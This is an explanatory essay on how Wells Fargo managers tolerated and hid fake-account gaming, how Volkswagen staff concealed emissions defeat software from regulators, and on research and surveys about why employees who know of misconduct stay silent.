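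Tolstedt and Matthew Raphaelson, who set the sales goals, generally treated objections to the goals as attempts to negotiate easier ones. According to many witnesses, Raphaelson told regional leaders that it was acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to get one good one. In August 2012, a member of his team worried that strict enforcement would make bankers too cautious and lose good sales. That concern is a reason to let bankers offer accounts, since a customer may not think of opening a savings account until a banker suggests it, but it doesn't justify opening accounts without permission.

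The same employee conceded that it would be hard to tell customers' honest mistakes from accounts that nobody should have sold. The bank could have asked the customers, as it did after the scandal, when it began sending an automatic email after each new account opened to confirm that the customer had authorized it. The check was cheap and the managers had specific reasons for suspicion, so by 2012 their failure to investigate met the test for wilful blindness.

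### Why 1 percent looked like good news

Reports of misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. The workforce also grew, but reports per employee still nearly tripled. Better detection could explain some of the rise, especially around the peak, when the first newspaper stories appeared. But up to 2012 the funding rate was also falling, which suggests that gaming really was increasing.

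When Stumpf asked in November 2013 how many people the Community Bank was dismissing for these violations, the answer was about 1,000 a year, or 1 percent of its staff. He and Tolstedt were pleased because they took it to mean that the other 99 percent were behaving properly. Raphaelson found a similar figure "mind boggling" because it was so low. He thought it showed that the bank's employees were more ethical than the general population, but added that he had no data to back this up.

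The 1 percent figure counted only the employees the bank had caught. If investigators were catching one offender in five, 5 percent of the staff were cheating each year. Claudia Russ Anderson, who was in charge of risk in the Community Bank, still defends the record. She told American Banker that 5,300 dismissals over five years, in a network of 6,000 branches, came to less than one person per branch per year. Her arithmetic is right, but the number of dismissals also depends on how hard a company looks for cheating. When the Community Bank searched for staff who had falsified customers' phone numbers, it flagged only those with 50 changes in three months. It also paused its active monitoring from late 2013 into early 2014, after Callahan and a colleague became worried about the number of dismissals. The colleague wanted to find the cause of the cheating first. Callahan had written that they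 were trying to limit the damage from further dismissals, hoping the newspaper story would not become national.

In May 2015 Stumpf wrote to a colleague that the problem was "not systemic" and that about two thirds of the dismissed employees had only gamed "the monitoring of the system", for example by changing customers' phone numbers. Staff changed the numbers so that the bank could not survey customers who might give a poor score. This corrupted the surveys, which mattered more than Stumpf realized because good survey results were one of his reasons for trusting Tolstedt's leadership.

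Departments outside the Community Bank could have corrected him, but each saw only part of the problem:

- The auditors rated the controls "effective" because the bank was catching offenders and dismissing them. They did not interview bankers to find out why the offences kept happening.
- The employment lawyers concentrated on lawsuits by dismissed staff, which were cheap. In 2013 they calculated that a year and a half of such cases had settled for less than $1 million.
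- Human resources held records on almost every case but had no means of combining them.

People in all these departments tended to think of gaming as employees cheating the bank. Well into 2015, they believed that it had not harmed customers, by which they meant that customers had paid no fees as a result.

They also deferred to the Community Bank. Wells Fargo told its divisional heads to run each business "like you own it", and the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could not give Tolstedt orders. In 2012 he asked her division whether its goals led to poor sales, and it gave him a jargon-filled presentation in which it dismissed some of his questions. When Tolstedt learned that Stevens had been talking to Loughlin, she told Stevens to stop. Russ Anderson told the head of corporate security that his reports made the problem sound "so much worse than it is". By the end of 2014 Loughlin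 thought the Community Bank had made good progress, and in February 2015 the bank lowered sales practices from a high risk to a medium one in its risk report to the board.

### How the dismissal figures disappeared

The board's audit committee had received papers mentioning sales gaming since at least 2002. The papers grouped it with matters such as embezzlement and expense fraud, in quarterly packages that could include a 150-page report. Executives did not describe sales gaming to the board as a noteworthy risk until February 2014, after the Los Angeles Times had written about it.

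In May 2015 the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, and the board's risk committee asked for an explanation. Stumpf told the staff preparing it that the directors would want to know how many people the bank had dismissed. A draft stated that about 1 percent of staff had lost their jobs over sales violations in 2013 and 2014. Someone deleted the figure during a call between the Community Bank and the legal team. The participants whom investigators interviewed all said they could not remember why. Wells Fargo's directors concluded from the emails that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had probably argued that the figure was unreliable. The head of internal investigations had defended the figure and supplied the exact counts.

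At the meeting, the committee learned of 230 dismissals. Several directors left thinking that the total was between 200 and 300, mostly in Southern California. They learned from the September 2016 settlement that the total was about 5,300. These numbers cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

| Number | What it counts | Period | When directors received it |
|---|---|---|---|
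| 230 | Dismissals from one investigation that began in Southern California | 2013–2014 | May 2015 (risk committee) |
| 2,522 | All dismissals and resignations over sales practices in the Community Bank | 2013–2014 | Missing from the May 2015 presentation |
| 2,287 | All dismissals and resignations over sales practices in the Community Bank | 2014–2015 | May 2016 (audit committee) |
| About 5,300 | Dismissals over sales practices | January 2011–March 2016 | September 2016 |

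For the same two years, the directors heard of one in every eleven dismissals. The table also complicates the directors' own account, because members of the audit committee knew in May 2016, four months before the settlement, that there had been thousands of dismissals.

### Whether the leaders meant to fix it themselves

The directors found that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson had kept the dismissal numbers from the board. They thought the two had probably done so "to give themselves freedom to address these issues on their own terms", and not to encourage misconduct. Some of the evidence supports this view. Tolstedt had set up the task force in 2002, and her division later built a unit to detect bad sales and cut its goals slightly for 2013 and 2014. Nobody found a sign that she wanted fake accounts. But the directors found no evidence that she had tried to measure the harm to customers, and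 they could not ask about her motives because her lawyers had advised her not to be interviewed and she declined.

Even if the directors were right that Tolstedt wanted to deal with the problem privately, that would have been a motive for suppressing the evidence. The board could have abolished the sales goals, which she did not want to do. Keeping the directors ill-informed left her free to make small changes and leave the sales model alone.

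The directors also had interests of their own. Four board members and a law firm they had hired conducted the investigation. One of the four, Stephen Sanger, had sat on the board since 2003 (Financial Advisor's *Best Banker in America Blamed for Wells Fargo Sales Scandal*). Another, Enrique Hernandez, chaired the risk committee that had received the misleading presentation. According to a background paper from the California State Assembly, the term "independent" applied to every director except the new chief executive. The findings came out two weeks before shareholders voted on whether to keep the board, and an adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against 12 of its 15 members (Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*). The board hired a crisis communications firm to manage the release, according to American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo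 board of misconduct gets a second look*.

A critic in *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called the directors' investigation nominally independent but "in-house". Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that the directors had largely ignored their own central role. The directors admitted three failings, such as not insisting on detailed plans from management, but all three were failures to push back hard enough against other people's mistakes.

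Wells Fargo's board had an interest in showing that executives deceived it. It also had an interest in finding that nobody meant to encourage fraud, since the bank still faced state and federal investigations. The dated emails and dismissal counts in the directors' account are therefore more reliable than their judgments about motive and about themselves.

### The cases against the executives

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, later took action against eleven former executives. It collected more than $43 million in penalties, mostly through early settlements. Three contested their cases and lost before the agency in January 2025, but by October all three had settled on terms far better for them.

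| Executive | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | Chief executive | $17.5 million penalty and a ban from banking |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of the Community Bank | Ban from banking; guilty plea to obstructing a bank examination |
| James Strother | General counsel | $3.5 million penalty |
| Michael Loughlin | Chief risk officer | $1.25 million penalty |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | Head of risk, Community Bank | $10 million penalty and a ban, replaced by a settlement with neither |
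| David Julian | Chief auditor | $7 million penalty, reduced to $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko | Audit director | $1.5 million penalty, reduced to $50,000 |

The OCC placed more blame on individuals than the directors did. The directors said the auditors had taken a narrow view of their job, and cut the pay of Julian, the chief auditor, as part of a collective penalty on senior leaders. In January 2025 the OCC found that Julian had personally failed to plan audits that would detect the misconduct and had not adequately escalated it, as Banking Dive reported. The OCC (2025) also found that Russ Anderson had failed to credibly challenge the incentive scheme.

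According to American Banker, the agency also accused her of misleading its examiners by telling them in 2015 that nobody lost their job for missing sales goals. Witnesses had told the directors that some people did. The memo without the dismissal figure also went to the OCC, so whoever deleted the figure kept it from the regulator as well as the board.

Russ Anderson denies the charges. Under the OCC's *Consent Order* (2025), she admitted nothing, the agency set aside its January decision, and both sides agreed that the order was not a ruling on the merits. The OCC (2025) had settled with Julian and McLinko in April. An OCC spokesperson says every case was justified, while Russ Anderson says people need to know only that a $10 million demand ended at zero.

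The amount may reflect the agency's legal prospects more than her conduct. Chris McNeil, the retired judge who heard the cases for the agency, speculated that it expected little support from the appeals courts. The OCC was not neutral either. Russ Anderson said it paid little attention to sales practices until the Los Angeles lawsuit, when people began asking why it hadn't acted sooner. Tolstedt's guilty plea is much firmer evidence of suppression, because she admitted obstructing a bank examination.

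### Shared denial and normalized deviance

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) offers one explanation of why so many informed people were so untroubled. In its model, members of a group all receive the same bad news about a joint project. Each can accept the news and stop investing effort, or ignore it and carry on. Ignoring it is comforting for a while but leads to bad decisions. If colleagues who ignore the news make everyone's losses worse, the truth becomes more painful to accept, so more people ignore it.

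Suppose the project has a probability *q* of being sound. Everyone carrying on is worth *G* to each member if it is sound and costs each member *L* if it is flawed. Let *d* be the share of a member's result that depends on what colleagues do. Shared realism and shared denial can both sustain themselves, among people who value hope to a moderate degree, when

(1 − q)(G + L) < d × L.

The left side reflects the ordinary temptation to believe in the project, and the right side reflects the extra loss that deluded colleagues cause. With q = 0.8 and G = L = 10, the left side is 4. If 80 percent of each person's result depends on colleagues, the right side is 8, and the group can settle into either state. If the share is only 30 percent, the right side is 3, and the group no longer has two stable outcomes. Bénabou also shows that subordinates tend to copy a leader's attitude to bad news when the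 leader's mistakes hurt them much more than their mistakes hurt the leader.

The reaction to the 1 percent figure looks like this kind of denial, and so does the way people remembered the Colorado case without the debit cards. Tolstedt's inner circle shared her views, and many observers believed that she ran the division as she thought Stumpf would want. But almost all her regional leaders thought the goals were unreasonable, perhaps because they had to meet them. The model also assumes that everyone sees the same news, whereas Wells Fargo's directors received a number eleven times too small.

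The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed a different mechanism in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor took each safe return as evidence that the damage was an acceptable risk, and they gradually accepted more of it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, their idea of what was normal had changed, so they were not knowingly breaking the rules.

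Much of what happened at Wells Fargo up to 2013 fits Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept known faults before the Challenger disaster. NASA's managers were reassured by each safe flight, and the bank's managers were reassured when an empty account closed after two months without a complaint or a lawsuit ended in a small settlement. They came to accept that customers put money into only 80 to 90 percent of new accounts, and the head of operational risk thought 1,000 dismissals a year was low and stable. The bank kept dismissing people for opening fake accounts, so it never came to regard the accounts as acceptable, but it did come to regard that many dismissals as normal.

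The deletion in May 2015 makes most sense if Russ Anderson and Tolstedt expected the directors to disagree that the problem was small, though they may still have believed it was small themselves. Normalization poorly explains the deletion, because by then the newspaper stories and the lawsuit had shown that outsiders did not find the practices normal, and the directors had asked for the number. Denial does not explain it well either, because someone who sincerely thinks that 1 percent is good news has no reason to hide it from people who will agree. If Russ Anderson and Tolstedt doubted the percentage, they could have given the directors the investigators' counts and explained their doubts.

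## How Volkswagen hid its emissions cheating from regulators

For nine years, Volkswagen employees hid software that made diesel cars meet pollution limits during official tests but exceed them on the road. The software was in about 585,000 cars sold in the United States.

The fullest public account is the Statement of Facts in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. Volkswagen accepted the statement as true in January 2017, when it agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements. The BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* reports that much of the statement came from an investigation by Jones Day, a law firm Volkswagen had hired. A company is unlikely to make such damaging admissions unless they are true. The statement's omissions are more suspect, because the wording needed Volkswagen's agreement and the company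 had an interest in keeping blame away from its board.

The statement uses letters in place of names, as in "Supervisor A". The posts and dates it gives for four of these supervisors match those in the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, a press release that names six employees charged over the scheme. The company's admissions do not bind these people, and the US charges are only accusations.

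### What the software did

The regulators' objective is cleaner air, and their metric is the pollution a car emits during an official test. A technician puts the car on rollers and drives it through a published pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. Because the pattern is standard, software can recognize it. When Volkswagen's software detected the test, it ran the emissions controls at full strength. The rest of the time it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog.

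Regulators call such software a defeat device. American law allows some software that weakens emissions controls, for example to protect an engine from damage, but the manufacturer must describe and justify each such function when it applies to certify a new model year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refuses to certify cars with defeat devices, and nobody may sell a new car without a certificate. Volkswagen's staff could therefore have disclosed the software in each year's application, but they left it out every time.

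Nitrogen oxides are a particular problem for diesel engines. A diesel burns its fuel in hot, compressed air with excess oxygen. This makes it fuel-efficient, but the heat causes some of the nitrogen and oxygen to combine, and the leftover oxygen prevents an ordinary catalytic converter from breaking down the resulting nitrogen oxides. Engineers can feed exhaust back into the cylinders to cool the combustion, but this produces more soot, which puts more strain on the soot filter. They can also spray AdBlue, a solution of urea and water, into the exhaust, but the car then needs a tank that somebody has to keep filled.

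Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, wrote software for its 3.0-litre engine that used less AdBlue, the fluid that cleans the exhaust, on the road than in tests. They did this to give buyers a bigger boot without extra trips to the garage for refills. If cleaning the exhaust properly took a litre of AdBlue every 500 kilometres, a car serviced every 15,000 kilometres would need a 30-litre tank. Halving the dose on the road would cut that to 15 litres.

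Volkswagen itself developed the smaller 2.0-litre engine. Its supervisors concluded that they could not build a diesel that both met the new American limits and attracted enough buyers. The limits did not force them to cheat, because they could have sold a less attractive car or none at all.

### The objections of 2006 and 2007

Selling diesel cars to Americans was an important goal for Volkswagen, and the project, known internally as US'07, centered on the new engine. The engineers borrowed the idea for the software from Audi. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the Audi function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it existed to cheat the emissions test, and could "absolutely not be used for US'07" in its current form.

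Staff used names for the software including "acoustic function," "switch logic" and "cycle beating," according to Jalopnik's *This Is How Deep Volkswagen's Cheating Scheme And Cover-Up Went*, which quotes the indictment. Only the first two could have described something harmless.

Richard Dorenkamp, who led the team designing the engine, allegedly authorized the defeat device in 2006 despite some employees' concerns. That autumn, lower-level engineers, backed by their supervisors, objected again and took the matter to the head of engine development. In November they explained to him what the software was for and how it worked. He decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

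Escalation had worked as companies say it should, because the engineers had got the facts to a manager who understood them and had the authority to stop the project. Disclosure would also have cost Volkswagen less then than at any later point, because it had not yet sold any of the cars. The company would have lost time, development costs and perhaps its American diesel plans, but it would have faced no penalty for cars on the road.

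His successor, Jens Hadler, faced the same choice within months. Technical problems had divided the team responsible for meeting the American limits, and its members clashed at a meeting that Hadler chaired on 5 October 2007. He let Dorenkamp's team proceed, knowing that the cars could pass only with the defeat device. Twelve days later, Hadler and others received a slide that described the software in explicit engineering terms. "We shall never present this anywhere and will also not distribute it," he replied, according to American prosecutors. In November he emailed Dorenkamp photos of himself with the governor of California at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

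### The hardware failures of 2012

The first cars went on sale for model year 2009, and a second generation with similar software followed in about 2011. Then parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the parts were failing because the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, with their emissions controls working. The designers had not built the exhaust system to run that way for long.

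The engineers could not explain the fault without explaining the cheating, so in July 2012 they described both in separate meetings with Heinz-Jakob Neusser, who ran engine development for the Volkswagen brand, and Bernd Gottweis, a supervisor responsible for quality and product safety. They brought a document that showed how the software worked. According to the Statement of Facts, each man understood its significance and told the engineers to destroy it.

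Neusser had joined Volkswagen only the previous October. He had not designed the device or approved it in 2006, so he could have reported it with less risk of incriminating himself than his predecessors. But reporting it would have meant stopping a flagship product, exposing the company to penalties on several years of sales, and exposing his new colleagues to an investigation.

The engineers then changed the software to detect emissions tests more accurately. Cars would start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they were on the rollers. To help the software recognize a test, the engineers added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns in the laboratory. Some employees again expressed concern and asked their superiors for a decision. Neusser authorized the new function in about April 2013, and after that he could not disclose the device without revealing his own decision.

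Volkswagen put the function into new cars and later added it to old ones during maintenance. Its employees told regulators and customers that the update, released around 2014, would improve the cars. The update was probably meant to reduce the breakdowns, so the claim was partly true, but it also improved the defeat device.

### Eighteen months of false explanations

In March 2014 Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had tested diesel cars on the road and found two Volkswagens emitting up to about 40 times the limit. The California Air Resources Board, which certifies cars for sale in the state, began working with the EPA to find out why.

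Engineers formed a task force to prepare the answers. In late April it showed Gottweis what the discovery of the device might cost, including substantial fines for each vehicle. Every car sold since 2009 had increased that cost, whether the company confessed or got caught. Neusser, Gottweis and the new head of the brand's engine development, among others, chose to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate. When an employee raised the American emissions problem by email in May, the head of engine development replied that he should "please treat confidentially" the issue.

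On 1 October 2014, Volkswagen employees told the California board that the differences came from driving patterns and technical issues. This explanation was harder for regulators to see through than a refusal would have been, because hills, cold weather and hard acceleration really can raise a car's emissions above its laboratory result. Volkswagen also offered software and hardware repairs. Each new explanation or repair gave the regulators something to check, and Volkswagen kept selling cars while they did.

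In January 2015 the California board refused to approve the 2016 model-year 3.0-litre cars until Audi confirmed that they did not share the emissions problem. On 24 March Audi employees lied to the board, saying the cars did not have the problem, though the cars had a defeat device of their own. The board approved the cars the next day.

The board asked increasingly specific questions about the 2.0-litre cars and ran further tests. By the summer, the regulators were threatening not to certify any of Volkswagen's model year 2016 vehicles. Volkswagen could not sell those vehicles without certificates, so hiding the device would help only if the company could still persuade the regulators. On about 18 August, supervisors including Neusser and the head of engine development approved a script for a meeting with the board. They hoped to get the new cars approved by continuing to conceal the device.

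### The employee who left the script

At the meeting in El Monte, California, on 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee told the board that some of the 2.0-litre cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. This was enough to show that the company had evaded the tests. Volkswagen later admitted that the employee had disclosed this "in direct contravention of instructions from supervisors".

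The statement does not include the employee's name or motive, so it is hard to know how much the employee acted from conscience and how much from a judgment that the script would fail. Either way, the regulators had made an admission more likely. They already had measurements that Volkswagen could not explain, and they controlled something Volkswagen needed. The engineers who objected in 2006 could only tell a manager, whereas this employee was speaking to officials who could act on the information and knew what to ask next.

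Volkswagen formally admitted the device to the California board and the EPA on 3 September. The head of engine development, who made the admission, gave the false impression that he had not previously known about the software. The EPA made its findings public on 18 September.

The admission covered only the 2.0-litre engine. Even after the scandal became public, Audi's representatives admitted roughly as much as the regulators had already worked out. When the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating with the 3.0-litre cars on 2 November, the company denied the same day that those cars had any forbidden software. Later that month Audi representatives acknowledged three undisclosed functions and conceded under questioning that one was a defeat device. They did not concede until July 2016 that parts of two of the functions met the definition of a defeat device.

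### A warning to save documents

A company that expects a legal case has to send its staff a notice, called a litigation hold, telling them to keep relevant records. On 26 August 2015, Volkswagen's American lawyers sent the text of one to an in-house lawyer at the company's German headquarters in Wolfsburg. The hold took effect there on 1 September, so staff had several days in which they could learn what they would soon have to keep.

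On 27 August the German lawyer met engineers to discuss the device. He told them that a hold was imminent and that they should check their documents, which several understood as advice to delete them. He repeated the recommendation on 31 August, and engineers and supervisors deleted files. The wording could protect him, because a careful lawyer might say the same thing before a hold. His later advice is harder to read as innocent. In mid-September, after the hold had taken effect, an employee asked him what to do with new documents that could harm the company. He said to keep new data on USB drives and to save only final versions on Volkswagen's system, and only if "necessary".

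At least two employees also asked staff at an engineering firm half-owned by Volkswagen to delete their copies. According to the statement, Neusser obtained a hard drive of supervisors' emails from a colleague's office on the day of the formal admission and later asked his assistant to throw it away. In all, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents to protect the company and themselves.

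Volkswagen recovered many of the files and told American prosecutors about the deletions. Prosecutors counted this in its favour but noted that the company had not voluntarily disclosed the emissions cheating.

### The amnesty of November 2015

Employees who knew about the cheating had good reason to fear telling Volkswagen's investigators, so in November 2015 the company offered an amnesty to those who reported what they knew by the end of the month. It promised not to dismiss them or sue them for damages, but it could not protect them from prosecutors. The offer covered only workers under the company's collective wage agreements, so it excluded senior managers.

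About 50 people came forward, according to German press reports. Volkswagen never published their testimony, so outsiders cannot tell which findings came from it and which came from recovered files and ordinary interviews. The number suggests that knowledge of the scheme, or of parts of it, extended well beyond the "couple of software engineers" whom Volkswagen's American chief executive, Michael Horn, had blamed. It also suggests that fear for their jobs had kept some of them quiet, although talking had also become less dangerous because regulators already knew about the device by November. The exclusion left the people most likely to know what the board had heard without protection if they talked.

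### What top management knew

The Statement of Facts does not establish who was the most senior person to know about the cheating. It uses "supervisors" to mean senior employees below the Management Board, the executives who run the company. Neusser, for example, was head of development for the Volkswagen brand and oversaw about 10,000 people, but he was not on that board.

The FBI filed a criminal complaint against Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's American environmental office. Citing cooperating witnesses, it claimed that executive management heard about the problem in July 2015 and "authorized its continued concealment". When the BBC reported this in January 2017, no court had tested the claim and Volkswagen had not admitted it. The agreed statement records a briefing on about 27 July 2015, but it identifies the audience only as supervisors and reports no decision. This may be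 a different meeting, or the same one with the most important names left out.

German courts have since convicted several managers, including four whom the Braunschweig Regional Court found guilty of fraud in May 2025. Their trial lasted almost four years (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). Claims Journal (2025) put the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion.

| Defendant | Role at Volkswagen | Sentence |
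|---|---|---|
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel engine development, 2007–2011 | 4 years 6 months in prison |
| Hanno Jelden | Senior engineer | 2 years 7 months in prison |
| Fourth defendant | Manager in diesel emissions control | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of engine development, later of all development for the brand | 1 year 3 months, suspended |

The court gave the longest sentence to Hadler, who was in charge when the first cars went on sale, and the shortest to Neusser, who took charge when the device was already in use.

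During the trial, the managers accused one another and especially Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until the scandal broke. They see themselves as scapegoats for failures at the top, according to heise online's *Emissions fraud*. Their accusations are weak evidence, since defendants would gain from blaming a superior whether or not he knew. Winterkorn was due to stand trial with them, but the court separated his case because of his health. When his trial opened in September 2024, he denied the allegations and rejected any responsibility, according to Daily Sabah's *Four ex-VW managers convicted of fraud in 'Dieselgate' scandal*.

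Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, was the highest-ranking executive convicted by mid-2023. A Munich court gave him a suspended sentence that June, according to DW's *Ex-Audi boss given suspended sentence in 'dieselgate' case* (2023).

None of the four Braunschweig convictions is final, because the verdict is under appeal. The fifth and last large fraud trial there opened on 24 November 2026, more than eleven years after the scandal broke, and four trials are now running in parallel (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *VW-Abgasaffäre*). The six defendants in the new trial are former Volkswagen managers and employees. Prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the illegal device and failing in their duty to stop the production and sale of more than nine million vehicles. The court has scheduled more than 150 hearings, the last in December 2028.

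That charge concerns people who let the cheating continue, whether or not they designed it. It is difficult to prove because prosecutors must show what each defendant knew while the cars were still on sale. The most helpful evidence would be documents like those that supervisors ordered destroyed in 2012 and employees deleted in 2015.

### Why nobody could call it a misunderstanding

Volkswagen's software checked whether the car was being tested and weakened the emissions controls if it was not. Outsiders might believe that driving patterns explained the higher emissions on the road, but engineers who understood the software could not. Managers at Wells Fargo, by contrast, could disagree about what an empty account meant.

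Someone had written the defeat device's code, and managers had explicitly approved it in meetings that other people remembered. An engineer who reported the cheating would also have had to report the people responsible, who were often the engineer's own colleagues or superiors. Volkswagen's managers could not have punished the people who built the device without creating a record of what it did, whereas Wells Fargo's managers could reassure themselves by pointing to the bankers they had dismissed.

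## Why people who know stay silent

Most employees who discover gaming, at Volkswagen or anywhere else, receive little of the profit that their silence protects. Many stay silent anyway.

A company can silence people without threatening anyone, just by never acting on what they report. Suppose an employee would give up $50,000 to see a problem fixed, and thinks a report has a 20 percent chance of getting it fixed. Reporting is then worth $10,000 to her on average. But she also thinks reporting carries a 10 percent chance of losing her job, which would cost her $150,000. That is an average loss of $15,000, so she stays silent. She would report if the chance of a fix rose to 40 percent or the chance of dismissal fell to 5 percent.

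Loyalty makes employees less willing to report gaming, because a report may end a friend's career. So does having taken part, because a banker who has opened fake accounts can't describe the practice without incriminating herself. Employees also have less reason to report the problem if they expect a colleague to do it, because their own report makes a difference only if nobody else comes forward.

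### How managers teach people to keep quiet

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, tried to explain why whole workforces, not just timid individuals, withhold bad news. Their theory, which they summarize in a shorter article, *Sounds of Silence*, begins with senior managers who fear criticism, especially from subordinates. These managers tend to believe that employees are self-interested, that senior management knows best and that agreement is healthy. They seldom ask for feedback, and when an employee objects to a plan, they assume the plan threatens the employee personally.

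Employees then work out together what this means for them, often from second-hand stories. If someone disagrees with the boss and later misses a promotion, colleagues may blame the disagreement. As the story spreads, speaking up comes to seem more dangerous than it is.

Morrison and Milliken did not test this theory in the 2000 paper. They cite a magazine survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. In 2003 they and a colleague interviewed 40 full-time employees from various industries, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. The third most common reason for silence was the belief that raising a concern would make no difference (NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee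 silence*). Forty interviews can show what reasons people give, but not how common each reason is.

Much of the theory fits Wells Fargo, where division head Carrie Tolstedt treated objections to the sales goals as haggling. The bank's directors found that even senior leaders in her division were often afraid to air contrary views, or discouraged from doing so. Regional leaders still objected for years, and Volkswagen's engineers took their objections to the head of engine development. Executives at both companies heard the warnings and carried on, which gave later witnesses good reason to think reporting was useless.

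Morrison and Milliken suggest bringing in new top managers to break a long silence. Volkswagen's experience is discouraging, because Heinz-Jakob Neusser was still new to his post when he told engineers to destroy their document about the device.

### Rules that people learn early

Employees can keep quiet even when their manager isn't hostile. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of people's beliefs about when speaking up is risky or out of place. According to HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, the first study used interviews with more than 230 employees at all levels of a multinational technology company. These employees held back ideas for improving a work process as well as complaints about their supervisors.

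The second study was a survey to see whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. In the last two, Detert and Edmondson built questionnaires for five of them:

- The boss will take criticism of a process as criticism of the person who designed it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
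- Speaking up harms your career.

Answers to these questionnaires improved predictions of who stays silent, even after accounting for other known factors. But the studies relied on self-reports, and someone who kept quiet for other reasons may adopt such a belief afterwards as an excuse.

The second and third beliefs especially discourage people from reporting gaming. An employee who notices a suspicious score rarely has solid data, because collecting it would take an investigation that only a manager can authorize. The boss she believes she should not bypass may also have a bonus that depends on the score. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that people may feel "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than sharp fear. Promising these people protection from dismissal would do little to get them to speak up.

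### Waiting for someone else

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested diffusion of responsibility, the idea that each witness feels less obliged to act when there are other witnesses. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom and heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure, which was actually a recording. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62 percent among those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent among those who thought four others were.

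The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed in 1985 that the same thing can happen among people who calculate. Let *n* employees know about a problem. Each gains *v* if anyone reports it, and whoever reports pays *c*, which is less than *v*. An employee is undecided between reporting and waiting when the chance that all the others stay silent equals c/v. If everyone reasons alike, the chance that nobody reports is

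(c/v)^(n/(n − 1)).

When c is 40 percent of v, a single witness always reports. Two witnesses both stay silent 16 percent of the time, and ten all stay silent 36 percent of the time.

Office colleagues have months to talk, whereas the students in the experiment had only minutes and were not able to talk. The model assumes that one report is enough, but at Wells Fargo hundreds of dismissed employees had already described the cheating, many of them blaming pressure to sell, and nothing changed. When managers ignore single complaints, extra witnesses make a complaint harder to dismiss, and each may be waiting for others to join them more than for someone to report in their place.

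### What the surveys find

The *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023) from ECI, an American nonprofit that studies workplace ethics, covers 42 countries. The Institute of Business Ethics (2024) surveyed 16 countries, and IFSC News' *4 in 10 workplace whistleblowers have experienced retaliation* (2024) gives the institute's figure for retaliation, meaning punishment for reporting. Gallup's survey, described in Kemp's *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved*, covers the United States.

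| Survey | Respondents | Knew of misconduct in the past year | Share of those who reported it | Share of reporters who said they suffered retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, 2022–23 (medians across countries) | 75,495 in 42 countries | 65% | 72% | 46% |
| Institute of Business Ethics, 2024 | Over 12,000 in 16 countries | 25% | 64% | 46% |
| Kemp, for Gallup, 2024 | 21,543 in the United States | 23% | 43% | Not given |

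All of this is self-reported, and people may exaggerate their own courage or blame a deserved bad review on retaliation. ECI also combined answers about 26 specific kinds of misconduct, which probably reminded people of incidents that a general question would miss. Its American retaliation figure was 22 percent in 2013, 44 percent in ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 71 percent in 2020 and 53 percent in 2022. Companies are unlikely to have changed that fast. ECI has changed the firms that collect its data, which may explain part of the movement.

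Most misconduct can come to light even when most people who know about it don't report it, though the title of Gallup's article suggests otherwise. If three people know about each incident and each independently has a 43 percent chance of reporting it, somebody will report about 81 percent of incidents. The true share could be much lower if all three stay silent because of the same fears.

People who stay silent are about as likely to think reporting is futile as to fear retaliation. In Gallup's survey, 22 percent of those who kept quiet thought nobody would act and 20 percent feared retaliation. The Institute of Business Ethics found 34 percent for each. Leaders and managers are somewhat more likely to speak up. Of those who knew of unethical behaviour, 55 percent reported it, against 39 percent of other staff. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, 43 percent of board members had kept a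 concern about misconduct to themselves in the past two years, against 19 percent of employees. That doesn't necessarily contradict the other figures, because EY's percentages are shares of everyone, including people who had no concerns, and board members probably hear of more misconduct.

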